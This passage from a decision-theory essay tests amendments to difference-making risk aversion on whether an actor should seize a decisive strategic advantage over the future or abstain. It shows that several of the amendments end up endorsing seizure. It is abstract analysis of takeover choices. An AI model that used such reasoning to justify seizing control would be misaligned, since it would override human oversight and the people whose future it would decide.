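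When the probabilities are unequal, the actor compares the options percentile by percentile. An option that stochastically dominates another is at least as good at every percentile and better at some, so it always gets the higher score.

An actor that sorts still measures from a default, unlike one that is risk averse about overall value. In the earlier insurance example, the default future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and seizing makes it worth 45 for certain. Sorting changes nothing in this case, so seizing still scores −30 and the actor abstains. If seizing were the default, abstaining would score −20 and the actor would seize. Sorting therefore prevents dominated choices but doesn't determine which option is the default.

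St Jules admits that sorting gives up part of the appeal of difference-making, which is about what one's choice would change in each state. In the test case, the sorted differences are 0 and x, even though seizing has a one-quarter chance of destroying a good future. An actor that abstained to avoid destroying a good future would have to stop counting that possibility.

Sorting also makes a donor's choice depend on people the donation doesn't affect, because the donor has to sort outcomes for the whole world. If the donor leaves those people out, the rule may again pick a dominated option. Including them can remove the caution that made the rule attractive, because enough background risk of the right kind can make any gamble with a higher average dominate one with a lower average. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* gives the example of a bet with an even chance of winning $12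 or losing $10. A background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make accepting the bet dominant, even if that background follows a normal distribution 99 per cent of the time. Anyone who respects dominance then has to accept the bet, however much they dislike risk. So with enough of the right background risk, any amendment that stops the rule from picking dominated options would also stop Mustafa from splitting his gift.

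### Measuring the difference in both directions

The original rule asks how seizing compares with abstaining, but not how abstaining compares with seizing. St Jules suggests doing both and subtracting the second score from the first. In the test case, this gives

(−37.5 + x/4) − (−37.5 − 3x/4) = x,

so the actor seizes for every x above 0.

But x is exactly twice the average difference. With r(p) = p², the deduction for spread is the same in both directions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. The amended actor therefore maximises expected value, and it avoids dominated options because it is no longer risk averse.

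On the utility model the result is stranger. Take the exponential curve used earlier, 1 − e^(−d/100), and suppose that the default future is worth 50 for certain. Seizing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it worth 1,000 and otherwise makes it worth 0, so it averages only 1. Measured from abstaining, seizing has an average utility of about −0.65. Measured from seizing, abstaining has an average utility of about −13, because it gives up 950 units if the gamble would have succeeded, and this curve weights large losses very heavily. The actor therefore seizes, although a risk-neutral actor would readily abstain. St Jules notes that amendments of this kind can favour risky options more than risk neutrality does, which would defeat the purpose for an actor considering a decisive strategic advantage.

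### An S-shaped curve

The actor could instead discount large gains and large losses alike. St Jules suggests a utility function such as the arctangent, which is steepest at zero and flattens in both directions. A gain and a loss of the same size then cancel, so the act in the tornado example scores zero.

The curve also passes the test case, where the actor seizes for every x above 0. It would pass whenever the two futures are independent. Regret theory, in its usual form, also averages a function of differences in which equal gains and losses cancel. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) report in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* that this criterion is consistent with stochastic dominance for independent gambles.

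It can fail when the futures are related. Suppose there are three equally likely states. The default is worth 0, 50 and 100 in them, and seizing is worth 50, 100 and 0, minus 1 in each state.

| State of nature | Value if the actor abstains | Value if it seizes | Difference made by seizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 49 | +49 |
| Second | 50 | 99 | +49 |
| Third | 100 | −1 | −101 |

The possible outcomes, sorted from worst to best, are 0, 50 and 100 for abstaining and −1, 49 and 99 for seizing, so abstaining stochastically dominates seizing. But if the utility of a difference d is arctan(d/50), seizing has an average utility of about 0.15, so the actor seizes. The curve is so flat at −101 that the loss of 101 counts for only 1.4 times as much as a gain of 49, although it is about twice as large. The actor would still seize if each sorted outcome of seizing were 16 units lower than the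 corresponding outcome of abstaining, instead of 1.

This mistake is worse than the one the amendment was meant to correct, because under the original rule the actor never seizes when abstaining is both the default and the dominant option.

### Why a different curve would not help

Changing the shape of the utility curve can't solve the problem. Suppose an actor gives each difference d a utility u(d), where u is continuous and u(0) = 0, and seizes if the average utility is positive. Suppose also that seizing only rearranges the default's outcomes among equally likely states, so both options offer the same chances of the same outcomes.

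The average utility of seizing must be exactly zero. If it were positive, the actor would still seize after we took a tiny amount off every outcome of seizing, and abstaining would then dominate. If it were negative, the actor would still abstain after we added a tiny amount, and seizing would then dominate.

Swapping two outcomes that are a apart gives differences of a and −a, so u(−a) = −u(a). Three outcomes separated by gaps of a and b, rotated as in the table, give differences of a, b and −(a + b), so

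u(a + b) = u(a) + u(b).

The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines, which means that the actor goes by averages.

A similar argument applies to rank weights. Take n equally spaced outcomes, one per state, and rotate them by m places. This makes n − m of the states better by m steps and the other m states worse by n − m steps. Measured in steps, the score is

−(n − m) + n × r((n − m)/n),

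which is zero only if r((n − m)/n) equals (n − m)/n. Since n and m can be any whole numbers with m smaller than n, r(p) must equal p for every fraction, and therefore everywhere.

By the same argument, measuring in both directions worked only because r(p) was p². With r(p) = p³, the deductions for spread don't fully cancel. If the default is worth 0, 50 and 100 in three equally likely states and seizing is worth 99, −1 and 49, the score for seizing minus the score for abstaining is about +9, so the actor seizes even though abstaining stochastically dominates.

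Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan use a further condition, super-additivity, to reconcile regret with dominance when gambles are not independent. A super-additive curve gives a large difference at least as much weight as the same difference split into two parts, whereas the arctangent gives it less. But a strictly super-additive curve would also lead to a dominated choice if the outcomes were rotated the other way. An actor that keeps a fixed default and compares outcomes state by state must therefore either ignore spread or sometimes choose a dominated option.

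### Doing without a privileged default

The remaining proposals change the default, which also answers the objection that no option deserves special status. Some of them reduce to familiar rules. If the default is the option with the highest average, every other option makes a negative difference on average and scores below zero, so the actor maximises expected value. If the default is a fixed outcome, such as the worst one conceivable, the actor subtracts the same constant from every outcome and is risk averse about overall value. Making the option with the lowest average the default doesn't help, because in the test case that option is abstaining, and the actor still abstains until x reaches 150.

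St Jules also considers a random default, which gives every available option an equal chance. One argument for it is that an actor who knew only how many options it had would choose among them at random. With this default, seizing scores x/2 more than abstaining in the test case, so the actor again seizes for every x above 0. But St Jules concedes that people are practically never so ignorant that they can't tell which option is doing nothing.

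Another approach uses each option as the default in turn and adds up the scores. With two options and r(p) = p², this also agrees with expected value. With three, the ranking of two options can depend on the third. One example is the earlier four-option case of an actor with one rival, changed so that there is no joint project and seizing makes the world worth 110 or 0 instead of 120 or 0.

| Default | Stop | Keep pace | Seize |
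|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −18.75 | −35 |
| Keep pace | −18.75 | 0 | −16.25 |
| Seize | −45 | −26.25 | 0 |
| Total | −63.75 | −45 | −51.25 |

With all three options available, the actor keeps pace. If stopping became impossible, the totals would be −26.25 for keeping pace and −16.25 for seizing, so the actor would seize, even though stopping was the option it liked least. Keeping pace had been ahead only because its results vary less from those of stopping than the results of seizing do.

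This breaks the principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. St Jules doesn't mind breaking it when there is an intuitive reason to. There hardly seems to be one here, since an actor who loses the chance to stop learns nothing new about how well anyone would govern.

Adding up the scores can also bring back the dominated choice. Suppose the actor in the test case has two ways of abstaining that lead to the same outcome in every state, such as announcing its decision on Monday or on Tuesday. Each way of abstaining gets a total of −37.5 − 3x/4, because it makes no difference relative to the other. Seizing is compared with both and does badly against each, so its total is −75 + x/2. The actor therefore abstains until x reaches 30, although seizing dominates both ways of abstaining. With five ways of abstaining, the threshold is 75, and it approaches the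 original 150 as the number grows. Listing several plans for seizing would instead favor seizing. St Jules suggests counting options in whatever way seems natural, and accepts that this may be fairly arbitrary. An actor that wanted a particular answer could easily find a natural-seeming list that gave it.

A more permissive version of the rule excludes an option only if another option does at least as well from every default and better from at least one. In the test case with x below 150, abstaining and seizing each do better than the other when they are the default, so the actor may choose either, including the dominated option.

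The actor could also compare options directly in pairs, with no default, but its preferences could then become cyclic, as regret preferences can. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that, for independent gambles, their regret criterion avoids cycles only if it uses an exponential function. Measuring in both directions with the exponential curve gives a criterion of this type. Under that criterion, the actor seized on a 1 in 1,000 chance. It is less clear what holds for regret preferences in general. Bikhchandani and Segal argued in 2011 that they can be free of cycles only if they amount to expected utility, and that someone with such preferences must be indifferent between options offering the same chances. Chang and Liu (2024) dispute the claim about indifference in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*.

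### Why the donor's safeguard does not carry over

An actor could also keep the rule unchanged but use it only where there is no danger of picking a dominated option. An option would pass the safeguard described earlier for donors if its worst payoff is better than its rival's and what each option adds is independent of the background.

In the test case, seizing dominates abstaining for every x above 0. The safeguard would still give the wrong answer if the actor relied on the payoffs alone, because abstaining seems to qualify. Abstaining adds 0 in every state, while the worst payoff from seizing is −100.

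The proviso about independence fails because the difference a seizure makes depends on the future it replaces. With x = 0, the correlation between the default's value and the difference made is about −0.71, even though the two futures are independent of each other.

The proviso holds with x = 0 only if seizing makes no difference at all. Seizing can't improve a default worth 100 or worsen one worth 0, so the difference it makes can have the same chances in both cases only if it is always zero. More generally, the value of the seized future would have to rise and fall one for one with the value of the default, apart from some unrelated gain or loss. A gift of bednets might come close to that, but taking over most of the decisions that shape the future doesn't. If the actor applied the rule only where the proviso held, the rule would give it no guidance about seizing control.

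### Where abstaining needs only ordinary risk aversion

Some of the caution survives without amendment. Suppose that abstaining leads to the default future, which is certain to be worth 50, and seizing gives an even chance of a future worth 0 or 120. Seizing has an expected value of 60, which is 10 more than abstaining. Neither option dominates the other, because abstaining is more likely to yield at least 50 and seizing is more likely to yield 120.

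An actor that is risk averse about overall value scores seizing at 120 × (1/2)² = 30 and abstaining at 50, so it abstains. An actor that is risk averse about the difference it makes also abstains, because seizing makes a difference of −50 or +70 and scores −20, while abstaining scores 0. The two calculations agree because the default is certain.

The proposed amendments give different results in this case. Striking out dominated options and sorting both leave the score at −20, so the actor abstains. Under r(p) = p², measuring in both directions gives +20, twice the average difference, so the actor seizes. The arctangent curve gives an average utility of about 0.08, so the actor seizes there too. These last two amendments therefore remove the rule's caution even where it does not lead to a dominated choice.

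Overall-value risk aversion supports abstaining here without relying on a default. If seizing counted as doing nothing, abstaining would make a difference of +50 or −70 and score −40, so an actor following the difference-making rule would seize. An actor that is risk averse about overall value would still score seizing at 30 and abstaining at 50, and so would abstain. It would do so whenever it gave an even chance a weight below about 0.42, which is less cautious than the 0.25 given by r(p) = p².

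The example assumes that 0, 50 and 120 cover everything of value. If they leave out things the actor can't affect, such as the past or life elsewhere in the universe, uncertainty about those things can change the answer. Suppose the value of those things is independent of the actor's choice and follows the heavy-tailed Laplace distribution used earlier. If its standard deviation is above about 250, seizing stochastically dominates abstaining, so an actor that is risk averse about overall value would have to seize.
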